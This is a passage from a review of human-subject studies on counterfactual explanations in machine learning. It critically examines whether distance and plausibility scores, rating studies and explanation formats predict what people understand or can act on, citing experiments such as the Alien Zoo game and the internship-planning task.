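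Participants saw the original case and the counterfactual side by side in a table. They judged whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five answers into an overall rating. People who gave a positive answer to one question tended to do so for the others, and a single dimension accounted for 74% of the variance. Domnich and colleagues suspected that a similar general impression lay behind their participants' ratings. However, one of the five questions is about the classifier's prediction, not the counterfactual, and few people can judge a prediction such as whether a mushroom is poisonous from a table.

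Four of the scores were sparsity, L1 proximity, the mean distance to the five nearest training cases and the trust score, which compares the distance to other classes with the distance to the counterfactual's own class. The other three were:

- the oracle score, which multiplies the probabilities that two separately trained classifiers give to the desired class;
- diversity, which is higher when the changed features carry unrelated information;
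- completeness, which is high when the counterfactual changes the features that mattered most to the original prediction.

The researchers correlated each score with the ratings. These were the main results:

| Data | Counterfactuals | Scores that correlated with ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, distance to training cases, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
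| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None | Weak, in both directions |
| All three together | 85 | Trust score | 0.307 |

Of the seven scores, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating (last row, p = 0.004), and the result holds after correcting for the seven tests. The correlation of 0.307 is still weak. The trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in overall rating, and with 85 counterfactuals the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.49.

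The other six scores had correlations below 0.1 in size over all the data, but combining the three datasets can hide relationships within them. Diversity correlated negatively with ratings of the mushroom counterfactuals and positively with ratings of the obesity counterfactuals, and these correlations largely cancel out. They differ by at least 0.75, nearly three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation even allowing for the number of correlations the researchers examined.

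The datasets differ in ways that could matter. The mushroom and heart-disease classifiers choose between two classes, and the obesity classifier chooses among seven. Nobody can act on a counterfactual about a mushroom, so the argument that smaller changes take less effort doesn't apply there. For mushrooms, any preference people have about the number of changed features must come from how easily they can follow the explanation or how much they learn from it.

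### Predictions worse than the average

Researchers often report several scores together, hoping that the combination captures what any single score misses. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues therefore tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven scores, using five types of statistical model. To test the predictions by cross-validation, they split the counterfactuals into five parts, fitted the model to four, predicted the ratings in the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part.

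The measure of success was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average rating).

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average rating every time. An ordinary linear regression can't score below 0 on the data used to fit it, because predicting the average every time is one of the possible fits. On new data its R² can be negative, which means its predictions were further off than the average would have been.

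Suppose three counterfactuals have ratings of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, and a model predicts 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1, so its predictions fall as the ratings rise. Its squared errors add up to 0.18, whereas predicting the average of 2.2 each time would give 0.08. R² is then 1 − 0.18/0.08 = −1.25, which is also the average R² for linear regression in the study.

Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did best, with a mean R² of −0.47. This figure may make their predictions look worse than they were. Common software calculates R² separately for each of the five parts and compares the predictions with that part's average, which nobody could know in advance. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues did not make the following calculation, which assumes that they used this method and that the ratings are roughly normally distributed. With only five or six counterfactuals in each part, ignoring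 the scores and always guessing the average of the other four parts would give an R² of about −0.49. The random forests would then have done about as well as this guess, so using the scores would have hardly improved or worsened the predictions.

Linear regression did worse because it had too little data. For heart disease it had to estimate up to eight numbers from 20 counterfactuals, and a model with so little data fits the noise in its sample. This also makes it hard to interpret the finding that predictions of satisfaction for heart disease got worse when the models used more than three or four scores. In a sample of 20, extra scores would make predictions worse even if each contained a little information about what people value.

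The best combination in that case reached an R² of 0.33 with a random forest, compared with an average of 0.07 over all combinations. But the best of 127 attempts will score well partly by luck, and only new ratings could show whether it would score as well again.

### Which way round are the ratings?

The signs of the correlations raise a more basic question. In the questionnaire, 1 stood for "Definitely Yes" and 4 for "Definitely No", so a *low* number meant approval. Before correlating the ratings with the scores, a researcher would normally reverse them, so that higher numbers mean better ratings. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues interpret their correlations as if they had done so, but their account of how they combined the ratings mentions no reversal. If they didn't reverse them, every correlation means the opposite of what they take it to mean:

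| Reported correlation | If high numbers mean approval | If low numbers mean approval |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: negative for sparsity and proximity | People preferred fewer and smaller changes | People preferred more and larger changes |
| Obesity: positive for completeness | People preferred changes to important features | People preferred changes to less important features |
| All data: positive for the trust score | A higher trust score went with better ratings | A higher trust score went with worse ratings |

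The average ratings suggest that the right-hand column is correct. They were 1.87 for understandability and between 2.12 and 2.20 for the other four questions. If low numbers mean approval, people on average found the explanations fairly easy to understand and were a little less happy with them in other respects. If high numbers do, they found the explanations hard to understand, and understandability got the worst rating of the five.

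An earlier study by the same group, *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), makes that second possibility hard to believe. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people who saw explanations of credit decisions the same five questions and coded the answers the same way. About 75% of those who saw counterfactuals found them understandable, but only about 40% found them detailed enough. Understandability was the strong point in that study, as it is in the 2026 averages if low numbers mean approval.

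The earlier study is also relevant to the mushroom result. In it, Liedeker and colleagues (2024) found that about 35% of participants considered an explanation with one feature detailed enough, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. These figures combine counterfactuals with two other types of explanation, but the pattern is expected, because a longer list contains more detail. In the mushroom data, sparsity correlated negatively with the rating for detail. This would be very odd if high numbers mean approval, because people would have rated explanations with fewer changes as more detailed, but it would fit the expected pattern if low numbers mean approval.

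The obesity data suggest the opposite. People seem more likely to prefer a counterfactual that changes the features that mattered most to the prediction than to find it less satisfying. The researchers could also have reversed the ratings for the correlations but printed the unreversed averages. It seems more likely than not that the reversal was omitted, at least for the averages, but only the original data or code could show whether it was also omitted for the correlations.

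The main conclusion, that the scores are weak predictors, holds whether or not the ratings were reversed. Reversing ratings changes the sign of a correlation but not its size, and it doesn't affect how well a model can predict them. But anyone using the results to choose between methods needs to know the correct signs. A developer who reads that higher trust scores go with better ratings might start selecting counterfactuals with high trust scores. If the coding was never reversed, the study is evidence that people would like those counterfactuals less.

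### What 25 to 30 counterfactuals can reveal

A sample of 30 can reliably detect only large correlations. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 within a dataset. For a true correlation of 0.3, the chance is only about one in three. The lack of significant results for heart disease is therefore weak evidence that the scores are unrelated to ratings in that dataset. The researchers reply that a score with a correlation below 0.3 would be of little practical use as a substitute for human judgement. That is reasonable, but a score with a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 could be of some use, and the study would often miss it.

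The number of counterfactuals matters more here than the number of participants, because each counterfactual contributes one average rating to the analysis. More raters would still help by making those averages more precise. The averages differed little between counterfactuals, with a standard deviation of 0.28 for satisfaction on the four-point scale. If individual answers about the same counterfactual have a standard deviation of 0.8, an average over 24 people has a standard error of about 0.16. Chance would then account for about a third of the variance in the averages, and no score could predict that part.

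Averaging also removes disagreement between people. A score adjusted to each person, as in Choudhury and colleagues' interviews, could in principle predict what each person thinks and still have no correlation with the average rating.

Using a single search method also limits the study. Researchers mostly use scores to rank methods, and scores can differ far more between methods than between the outputs of one method. On the Adult data, for example, FlowCF and DiCE differed by a factor of more than 50 in how far they moved the numerical features. People might notice a contrast of that size even if they are indifferent to the smaller differences in this sample. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues also sampled the method's outputs in their natural proportions, so extreme scores were presumably rare. A sample with more very high and very low scores would have made any effect of each score easier to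 detect.

These limits all make a relationship harder to find, so they weaken the case against the scores but aren't evidence for them. They also don't affect the finding that the mushroom and obesity data gave clearly different results. A score that goes with better ratings in one task and worse ratings in another can't serve as a general proxy for judged quality, whichever direction the ratings run.

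### Ratings, intentions and behaviour

Neither study supports treating a low distance as a sign that people will think well of an explanation. Tominaga and colleagues found no relationship between distance and acceptance, but the hidden rule in their experiment could have masked one. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues found no relationship that held across their three datasets, but with their samples they could have missed a moderate one. These weaknesses are unrelated, so the two studies are unlikely to have both overlooked a strong and general preference for small changes.

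Distance seems to predict whether people say they would follow a plan better than it predicts how they rate the plan as an explanation, at least among short plans. This is probably because applicants think about effort, which distance roughly measures, when they say whether they would follow a plan, but compare the plan with what they believe about banks when they judge whether it explains the refusal. A change can be too small to be a credible reason for a refusal. A lender that picked the plan its customers were most willing to follow could therefore easily pick one they did not believe as an explanation.

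Liedeker, Ell and colleagues did not ask about willingness to act, which they suggest may be one of the missing factors in how people judge explanations. Tominaga and colleagues did ask about it, but they paid participants ¥100 (less than a US dollar) and the loan was imaginary, so saying yes committed nobody to anything.

Neither team observed what people could do with an explanation. Participants who rated a mushroom counterfactual as understandable never had to predict how the classifier would treat another mushroom. The person who would have changed working hours "in a heartbeat" had no real loan at stake, and under the bank's rule the change would not have got them one.

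## Do close or realistic counterfactuals teach people more?

Asking people to predict how the system treats new cases is a stricter test of an explanation than asking them to rate it. Close counterfactuals could help people make these predictions because they change little, so people can see which feature made the difference. Realistic ones could help by showing what cases in the other class usually look like, which should help people recognise more of them.

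Two experiments from 2022 seem to give conflicting evidence on whether close or realistic counterfactuals work better. Players of an online game did better with close counterfactuals, whereas people who corrected misclassified images made large changes that turned the images into typical members of the right class.

### Feeding aliens

The game comes from *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), and Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, used it to compare two kinds of counterfactual. Each player looks after a pack of ten aliens and has to work out which of five unfamiliar plants to feed them. The game repeats these steps six times:

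1. The player chooses up to six leaves of each plant.
2. A decision tree predicts a growth rate between 0 and 2, and the game multiplies the size of the pack by it.
3. The player chooses again, and the pack grows or shrinks again.
4. A feedback screen shows both choices and, for each, a counterfactual combination that would have worked better.

The players don't know the rule for growth. More of plant 2 makes the pack grow, but only when combined with one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 make no difference.

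One group received the closest counterfactuals, and the other received only counterfactuals that appeared in the tree's training data, which Kuhl and colleagues call plausible. Suppose a player feeds the aliens four leaves of plant 4 and one of plant 5. The closest counterfactual could reduce plant 4 to two leaves. If that combination is missing from the training data, the plausible one might also add a leaf of plant 1, and the player couldn't tell which change mattered.

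Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible group to do better. They recruited 100 people online and excluded 26, mostly for inattentive or repetitive answers, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. In the table, d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Closest | Plausible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack size after feeding 11 | Larger | Smaller | d = 0.69, p = 0.012 |
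| Pack size after feeding 12 | Larger | Smaller | d = 1.10, p < 0.001 |
| Correct answers about which plants matter (of 5) | 2.85 | 3.21 | p = 0.26 |
| Rating of how much the feedback helped | 3.70 | 3.64 | p = 0.97 |
| Rating of how usable the feedback was | 3.78 | 3.61 | p = 0.51 |

The closest group achieved more, but its members did not report a better experience or identify more accurately which plants mattered. Only the plausible group identified those plants significantly better than guessing, which would give 2.5 correct answers.

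Pack size is an imperfect measure of learning. The game multiplies the pack each time, so early differences grow. If two players have 10 and 12 aliens halfway through and then choose equally well, multiplying their packs by 1.5 each time, they finish with about 114 and 137. The large gap at the end therefore doesn't show that the group given the closest counterfactuals was still learning faster. Players could also do well by copying the suggested combination without working out the rule.

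The game is an even weaker test of realism. The full dataset contained every combination of plants equally often, so no diet was more typical than any other. The training data were a sample of it, taken so that the closest and plausible counterfactuals would differ. If the sample was random, it included about 28% of the combinations, and the nearest suitable training case would usually have been within a leaf or two of the closest counterfactual. So the plausible group saw slightly larger changes that gave them no extra information about what real cases look like. The experiment is some evidence that unnecessary changes get in the way of learning, but it can't show that realistic examples get in the way.

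Kuhl and colleagues suggest that novices cannot benefit from plausibility in a world they know nothing about. They add that larger changes may be harder to process, and that a near miss may motivate players to improve.

*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) used a later version of the game, in which each player has a single alien and limited time to find plants. The study compared DiCE, a method called UFCE that uses feedback from the player, and no explanation. It analysed data from 70 of the 101 participants, and 24 of those 70 received no explanation. UFCE improved performance, comprehension, satisfaction and trust, and players relied on its suggestions more than on DiCE's. The two methods differ in more than closeness or realism, so the result isn't evidence in favour of either property.

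### Predicting a drink-driving app

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested people's understanding without letting them copy the answer. The 127 participants learned about a simulated app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses three numerical features (units drunk, body weight and duration of drinking) and two categorical ones (gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty).

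In the training phase, participants judged 40 people as over or under the limit. After each answer they saw the app's decision and, depending on their group, one of three texts:

- a counterfactual, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have put John under the limit (41 people);
- a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units" (43 people);
- a plain description, such as "John is over the limit" (43 people).

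They then judged 40 new people without feedback or explanations. For each one, the screen named a feature to consider.

Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the description group 59.0%. Only the difference between counterfactuals and descriptions, about two more correct answers in 40, was significant. Warren and colleagues report this difference as d = 0.22, although their means and standard deviations imply a value of nearly 0.6. The counterfactual group was more satisfied than the causal group (d = 0.76) and trusted the app more (d = 0.88), even though its predictions were not significantly more accurate.

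Each counterfactual changed one feature by roughly the smallest amount that would reverse the decision. The experiment therefore shows that close counterfactuals can teach people a little, but not whether realistic ones would teach them more.

### Why categories may be easier to learn

The type of feature mattered more than the type of explanation. Between training and test, accuracy rose for gender (d = 0.50) and stomach fullness (d = 0.39) but not for the three numerical features. In the test, people did much better on gender than on weight or duration (d = 0.96 for both).

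A category with two values is easy to learn about because a single counterfactual covers both. Being told that Mary, who weighs 75kg, would have been under the limit at 80kg shows people only one point on the boundary, and the weight threshold depends on how much she drank and for how long. Accuracy in the test also tended to fall as the number of values rose. Duration had 60 values in the materials and weight had 36. People may therefore find a feature hard because it has many values, rather than because it is a number.

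The way Warren and colleagues chose their cases also made the categories easier. In each gender case, switching the person's gender would reverse the decision. For the same drinks, the app estimates a higher blood alcohol level for a woman than for a man, so every woman in these cases was over the limit and every man was under it. Anyone who noticed this could answer all the gender cases correctly. A similar rule about empty stomachs would work for the stomach cases, but no equally simple rule would work for weight or duration. The advantage of categories could be much smaller with cases chosen another way.

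The advantage for categories was also similar in all three groups, including the one that saw only descriptions, so people may have learned more about categories from the cases and the feedback rather than from counterfactuals. Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022) conclude in *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand* that counterfactuals that change a category should be better, which is more than this evidence supports. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a thesis that includes the drink-driving experiment and two more, with 136 and 211 participants, again found that people understand explanations about categories more easily.

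If the advantage is real, a distance that counts a change of category the same as some fixed numerical change will misrepresent how much people learn from each. A single weighting of these changes also can't represent both ease of learning and effort, so one that suits teaching may be wrong for recourse. An applicant can't change her gender, so a distance used for recourse should treat that change as infinite, yet a counterfactual about gender may be the easiest for her to learn from. A counterfactual about a new degree may likewise be easy to understand, even though the degree could take years to get.

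Counterfactuals that change a category are also rare. Warren, Smyth and Keane searched seven datasets for pairs of real cases that received opposite decisions. In five of them, almost none of the pairs that differed in three or fewer features included a change of category. They propose converting numerical changes into categories before showing them to people. An applicant might then learn that her income must go from "low" to "medium", which is easy to remember but doesn't tell her how much she has to earn.

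### Single values and ranges

A counterfactual can also give a range of values instead of a single value. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested this with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw the closest counterfactual that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. A second group saw a range for each feature, 10% as wide as the feature's full range. A third saw an importance score for each feature, and a fourth saw no explanation.

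For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's prediction and the explanation before estimating the true price. The group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The estimated improvement for the group with single counterfactuals was three quarters as large and not significant (p = 0.079). The types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, so Röber and colleagues overstate the result when they describe ranges as clearly superior.

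Participants could reduce their errors at this stage just by staying closer to the model's prediction, so smaller errors don't necessarily show better understanding. The next 20 houses were a better test of understanding because participants had to predict the model's output before seeing it. No group did significantly better than any other. An explanation can therefore help people use a model's prediction without enabling them to make the same prediction themselves.

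### Correcting misclassified images

In the image experiment by Delaney and colleagues, participants made their own counterfactuals. They did not compare or rate any, although the experiment is often read as evidence that people prefer realistic ones. Each of 42 computer science students saw 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. For example, a student might be told that an image of a 5 had been labelled as a 3, and would then edit it with a pen and eraser to help the program label it correctly. Half the students were asked only to edit the image, and the other half to make the smallest possible changes.

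The students changed the images more than three of the four search methods did, including Wachter and colleagues'. Students told to make the smallest changes made smaller ones, but these were still larger than the three methods' changes. The students' digits were also more typical of the correct class. They were more similar to the class prototypes than any method's images were, and their dropout average, which reflects the network's confidence, was 0.94, compared with 0.66 for the best of the methods.

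Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' versions of each digit and scored the result, which complicates the comparison. Averaging cannot explain the large distances, because the average image can't be further from the original than the students' images were on average. But it probably makes the images seem more typical than they were, because it removes individual quirks.

The students also didn't have a fair chance to find the smallest change. They had no way to calculate where the decision boundary was, and a pen can't make the faint changes to hundreds of pixels that an algorithm can. Someone who wants to make sure a program recognises a 5 also has good reason to draw an obvious one.

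In a pilot, five people edited 30 sketches of objects. When the network had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms made almost invisible changes to a few pixels. Adding the blades is a large edit by L1 distance because they take up many pixels, but a person sees it as adding a single part.

### CARE and Wachter's search

In a small survey, *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations* (Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, 2022) asked people which counterfactuals they preferred. It collected 135 responses about a fictional person, Charlie, who was predicted either to earn less than $50,000 or to fail a course. Respondents judged counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' search and from CARE, a method that keeps close to real cases and makes related features change together.

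Of the participants, 113 preferred CARE and 22 preferred the older search. On average, they also found CARE's suggestions less surprising, more realistic and more sensible. But everyone saw CARE first, and it offered five suggestions while the search offered one. The researchers had also prevented CARE from lowering Charlie's age, while the search sometimes suggested lowering a student's age.

These differences may account for much of the preference. The 69 people who judged the income predictions rated CARE significantly better only on the number and variety of its suggestions. The older search had a slight advantage on whether Charlie could realistically follow the advice. That search often suggested being older, which Spreitzer and colleagues think people accepted because everyone gets older without trying. The survey didn't test whether anyone understood the classifiers better afterwards.

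### Why the results seem to conflict

The game measured how well people used explanations, and the image experiment recorded what they drew, so both results could hold for the same person. Someone might draw a typical 5 to correct a program, yet learn more about the program from seeing the smallest change that makes it classify a 3 as a 5.

Prior knowledge could also explain the difference. The students knew what a 5 looks like before they started, so they could aim for a typical one. Participants in Kuhl and colleagues' study had no prior knowledge of alien diets, and the data had no typical diet.

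The data format also matters. Close counterfactuals may work well in tables and badly in images because people can't learn from a change they don't notice. Anyone can see in a table that a plant has two fewer leaves, but the smallest change to an image may be invisible.

With images, though, the closest real example doesn't always teach people more than a generated one. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people had to identify a flawed game-playing agent. They were significantly more successful with either generated images or nearest-neighbour examples than with no counterfactuals. Many also said it helped to have the changes highlighted, which fits the idea that people have to notice a change to learn from it. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), another experiment with game-playing agents, generated counterfactuals raised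 the average score for understanding the agents' strategies from 0.8 to 1.65 but did not make people more satisfied.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary closeness and realism independently. It needs data in which some combinations of features are common and others rare, so that counterfactuals can differ in realism. Each of four groups would receive one type of counterfactual: close and realistic, close and unrealistic, distant and realistic, or distant and unrealistic. All the counterfactuals should be valid and change the same number of features.

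An experiment could test the effect of prior knowledge by showing half of each group the features under familiar names, such as income and savings, and the other half the same numbers under invented names. The familiar version would have to match what people already expect, or their knowledge could mislead them. Another version could show the same cases as pictures, with every change large enough to see. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* uses a suitable procedure. People first see cases with explanations, in a familiar or unfamiliar domain, and then predict the decisions in new cases without help. Afterwards, participants could make their own counterfactual and choose between a close one and a realistic one.

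If closeness itself helps people learn, both close groups should predict better, whatever the features are called. If realism helps only people who know the subject, it should help only when the features have familiar names. If the conflict comes from measuring different outcomes, people should make or choose realistic counterfactuals even when they predict better after seeing close ones.

If people vary as much as they did in the drink-driving study, the experiment would need about 160 people in each of the two groups compared to reliably detect a difference of one correct answer in 40. The test should include both borderline and ordinary cases, with separate results for each. Close counterfactuals show where the boundary is, so they may help most with borderline cases, while typical examples may be enough for ordinary ones. A test made up mostly of one kind of case could therefore favour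 one type of counterfactual.

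## Do the explanations people prefer help them most?

Someone can understand how a classifier works and still make a poor plan for changing its decision. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested such plans in three experiments, reported in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. Participants received an explanation for a refused application and used it to prepare a new one. The researchers recorded whether the new application succeeded, how long it took and which explanation participants preferred.

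They compared counterfactuals with reason codes, which list the features that mattered most in order of importance. Versions of these are common in credit scoring. A US lender that refuses someone credit must state its "principal reasons", but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A refusal letter can therefore mention an applicant's income without saying how much more she needs.

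### Planning a second application

Each participant played a career counsellor at a college. A hiring manager had rejected a student for an internship and given feedback that contained the explanation. The student's résumé showed between 0 and 5 stars for each of four skills. The participant chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters, and each course added one star. The student needed to be accepted as soon as possible because she was struggling to pay her rent and might have to drop out. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents if their plan succeeded within two semesters (the fastest possible), 1 cent if it took three and nothing if it failed.

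Neither the classifier nor the method that produced the explanations took the timetable into account. The student could finish the counterfactual's courses in two semesters with a suitable timetable, but needed three with an obstructive one, although another successful plan took only two. The obstructive timetable also affected the reason codes, because it offered no course in the most important skill in the first semester.

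Every participant worked with both types of explanation and every kind of timetable, three times each. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, which left 100, 100 and 102 participants. In the table, r is the size of the difference, where 0.1 usually counts as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large.

| Compared with reason codes | Measure | Reason codes | Other format | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
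| One counterfactual | Accepted | 77.2% | 78.5% | 0.06 (not significant) |
| One counterfactual | Semesters, suitable timetable | 2.08 | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| One counterfactual | Semesters, obstructive timetable | 2.47 | 2.90 | 0.61 |
| Bar chart of importance | Accepted | 79.2% | 81.0% | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Bar chart of importance | Semesters, suitable timetable | 2.06 | 2.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
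| Bar chart of importance | Semesters, obstructive timetable | 2.52 | 2.62 | 0.27 |
| Two counterfactuals | Accepted | 72.3% | 88.1% | 0.51 |
| Two counterfactuals | Semesters, both plans suitable | 2.01 | 2.00 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Two counterfactuals | Semesters, one plan suitable | 2.34 | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| Two counterfactuals | Semesters, both plans obstructed | 2.36 | 2.95 | 0.75 |

Upadhyay and colleagues expected a single counterfactual to get more students accepted, since it gives them a plan that works, but it made no significant difference. When the timetable obstructed that plan, students given counterfactuals were accepted later. Their successful applications took an average of 2.90 semesters, which means that only about 10% took two semesters, compared with 53% for reason codes.

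### How one plan hides another

A counterfactual might require a loan applicant to earn $10,000 more when she can't take on extra shifts because she has children to look after, which the bank doesn't know. In Upadhyay and colleagues' example, she might still be able to use less of her credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card, but the counterfactual doesn't include that option.

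The classifier's weights show how this could happen in the experiment. One star adds 0.8 points in the most important skill and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the others. Suppose the student needs 2.1 more points and each skill has two courses, in different semesters. These assumptions are not in the paper, but they reproduce its count of seven successful plans, only one of which takes two semesters under the obstructive timetable.

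- The nearest counterfactual uses two courses in the top skill and one in the second: 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1. The top skill's courses are in the second and third semesters, so this plan takes three semesters.
- The quick plan uses one course in the top skill, two in the second and one in the third: 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.1.

The counterfactual doesn't indicate that the quick plan exists. Reason codes don't name either plan, but a counsellor can use their ranking to choose another skill when the top one isn't available.

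Participants' accounts of their last task support this explanation. Most people given a counterfactual followed it closely, though a minority departed from it to save time. Most people given reason codes and an obstructive timetable took courses in the top three skills and concentrated on the second, as in the quick plan. One explained that "Time here was more important than the elective". Others took as many courses as they could in the top skill, including one who "wasn't focused on how fast" the student could finish.

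Participants had also practised on obstructive timetables, and the software had prompted them to try again if their plan took three semesters. So they had reason to suspect a faster plan might exist, but most still followed the counterfactual.

The second experiment added bars to the reason codes to show each skill's importance. The bars didn't raise acceptance, and with an obstructive timetable they led to slightly later acceptance. One participant said the top skill had "almost double the importance of the others so I took 2", which is the choice that slows a plan. The delay was clear only among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking (2.60 semesters against 2.45). Upadhyay and colleagues suspect that these participants paid more attention to the bars.

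In the third experiment, participants saw two counterfactuals. When one suited the timetable, they usually chose it, and their students got in sooner than with reason codes. When neither suited the timetable, most participants still followed one. One participant wrote that "no matter what" the student would come close to eviction, although a two-semester plan was available.

### Speed against certainty

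The average number of semesters leaves out failed applications, so it can make a risky format look better than it is. The following estimate, which is not in the paper, includes the failures in the third experiment by applying each format's overall acceptance rate to the timetable that obstructed both plans.

| Outcome | Reason codes | Two counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after two semesters | 46% | 4% |
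| Accepted after three semesters | 26% | 84% |
| Refused again | 28% | 12% |

With reason codes, far more students got an internship early, but more than twice as many ended up without one. The two counterfactuals do better overall if an internship after three semesters is worth more than about 73% of one after two. Under the bonus scheme, it was worth 20%. A value that low may be right for a student who is about to lose her home, but a mortgage applicant who can wait half a year might well prefer the safer plan.

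Courses were also free in the task. In the reconstruction above, the quick plan takes four courses and the counterfactual takes three, but participants lost nothing by using all four. A real student might have to pay for the extra course.

### The least popular format

At the end of each experiment, participants saw a refused résumé with both formats and chose the one they preferred. Only 26%, 24% and 25% chose reason codes. (The paper gives effect sizes above 3 for these preferences, which is impossible for r. Its own formula gives about 0.5.)

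People who preferred counterfactuals liked the exact numbers and said they made choosing courses easier. Those who preferred reason codes found them more flexible, and one said the list "reads like I have more of a choice".

The majority's preference was reasonable given what they knew. The question did not include a timetable, and participants knew how many of their applications had succeeded in total, but not how many had succeeded with each format. When nothing blocks the plan, a counterfactual is at least as good as reason codes and takes less thought.

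People in a rating study don't see the obstacles either. Going by preferences alone, researchers would have ranked reason codes last all three times and recommended the counterfactual that delayed students with an obstructive timetable and the bar chart that gave no measurable benefit. The studies described earlier, which measured ratings and stated willingness to act, can't rule out a similar gap between preference and benefit.

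### Ranges and single points

Ratings and performance do sometimes agree. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested two types of counterfactual on 252 people who imagined being refused a loan. One type gave a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854. The other gave a range, such as $412 to $1,013, and guaranteed approval as long as every feature stayed within its range. Each participant saw one type, presented as a table, sentences or number lines.

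Twelve questions tested whether participants could pick the change most likely to get an application approved, predict the decision on an altered application, and identify which feature of an approved application could change the least before the application was rejected.

| Measure | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding (of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
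| Confident predictions (of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Ranges also increased satisfaction and trust. Presentation style had no clear effect on understanding, but people shown number lines answered the questions in 6.0 minutes, compared with 8.2 minutes for people shown sentences.

Much of the advantage probably comes from the questions. The explanation stayed on the screen, and people shown ranges could often answer by checking whether a value lay inside its range. Of these 127 people, 59 described doing this. Of the 125 shown single values, 45 judged applications by how close they were to the counterfactual, which is unreliable because a nearby case can lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Ranges gave no significant advantage in Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment, where people had to predict the model's output without help.

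Self-rated understanding and confidence together accounted for 24% of the variation in correct answers. But VanNostrand and colleagues combined the two groups for this calculation, and ranges had raised all three measures. A rough estimate from the group averages suggests that about half of the 24% comes from the difference between the groups, so the ratings are less useful for predicting which individuals understood the system.

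Ratings may have matched performance here because the explanation contained almost everything needed to answer the questions. In the internship task, the best plan also depended on a timetable that the explanation did not include. People can probably tell how clearly an explanation answers a question, but they have little way of noticing an alternative it leaves out.

Ranges wouldn't have solved the internship problem either. A set of ranges that included both plans in the reconstruction would also include a plan with only one course in each of the top two skills. That plan earns only 1.3 points, so the guarantee would fail. Ranges can show how far each feature may vary, but not that more of one skill can make up for less of another.

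### The case for counterfactuals

The participants in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments planned for imaginary students. A counsellor might follow a hiring manager's advice out of caution, but a real student who could be evicted has a stronger reason to look for a faster route, and she knows her own circumstances without reading them off a timetable. We do not know whether this would make her question the counterfactual.

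The researchers also built the obstruction into the task, so the experiments show that counterfactuals can delay people but not how often they do. In the first experiment, counterfactuals led to acceptance 0.08 semesters earlier than reason codes when the timetable suited the recommended plan, and 0.43 semesters later when it didn't. On those figures, reason codes lead to earlier acceptance on average if obstacles affect more than about one case in six. Upadhyay and colleagues consider obstructed plans the more realistic case, because no algorithm can take account of everything that matters to a person. That is plausible, but many of the circumstances an algorithm misses will not affect the plan it recommends.

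Offering several counterfactuals recovers part of the loss. The second counterfactual helped when it suited the timetable, and a lender could offer more than two, as COLS does. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues in which several counterfactuals improved actual and self-rated understanding compared with one. Lenders may resist offering several, since enough counterfactuals would let applicants work out the decision rule or game it.

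Reason codes had unusually favourable conditions, because every skill could improve, every extra star helped, and the list gave the true order of the classifier's weights. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) examined lists for credit models, where none of these conditions is guaranteed. Each list gave the four most important features according to SHAP, a common method that divides responsibility for a prediction among the features. For a logistic regression on the HELOC credit data, 77% of refused applicants received a list with no feature that, changed alone, would have got them approved.

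That test is strict, because 37% of the refused applicants needed to change at least two features together, and a list might still have helped them. In the reconstruction of the internship task, no single skill was enough either, yet most participants succeeded. But another 22% of the refused applicants could not have gained approval through any change the researchers allowed. A list of reasons could lead these applicants to improve features in vain, whereas a thorough search for a counterfactual would show that none exists.

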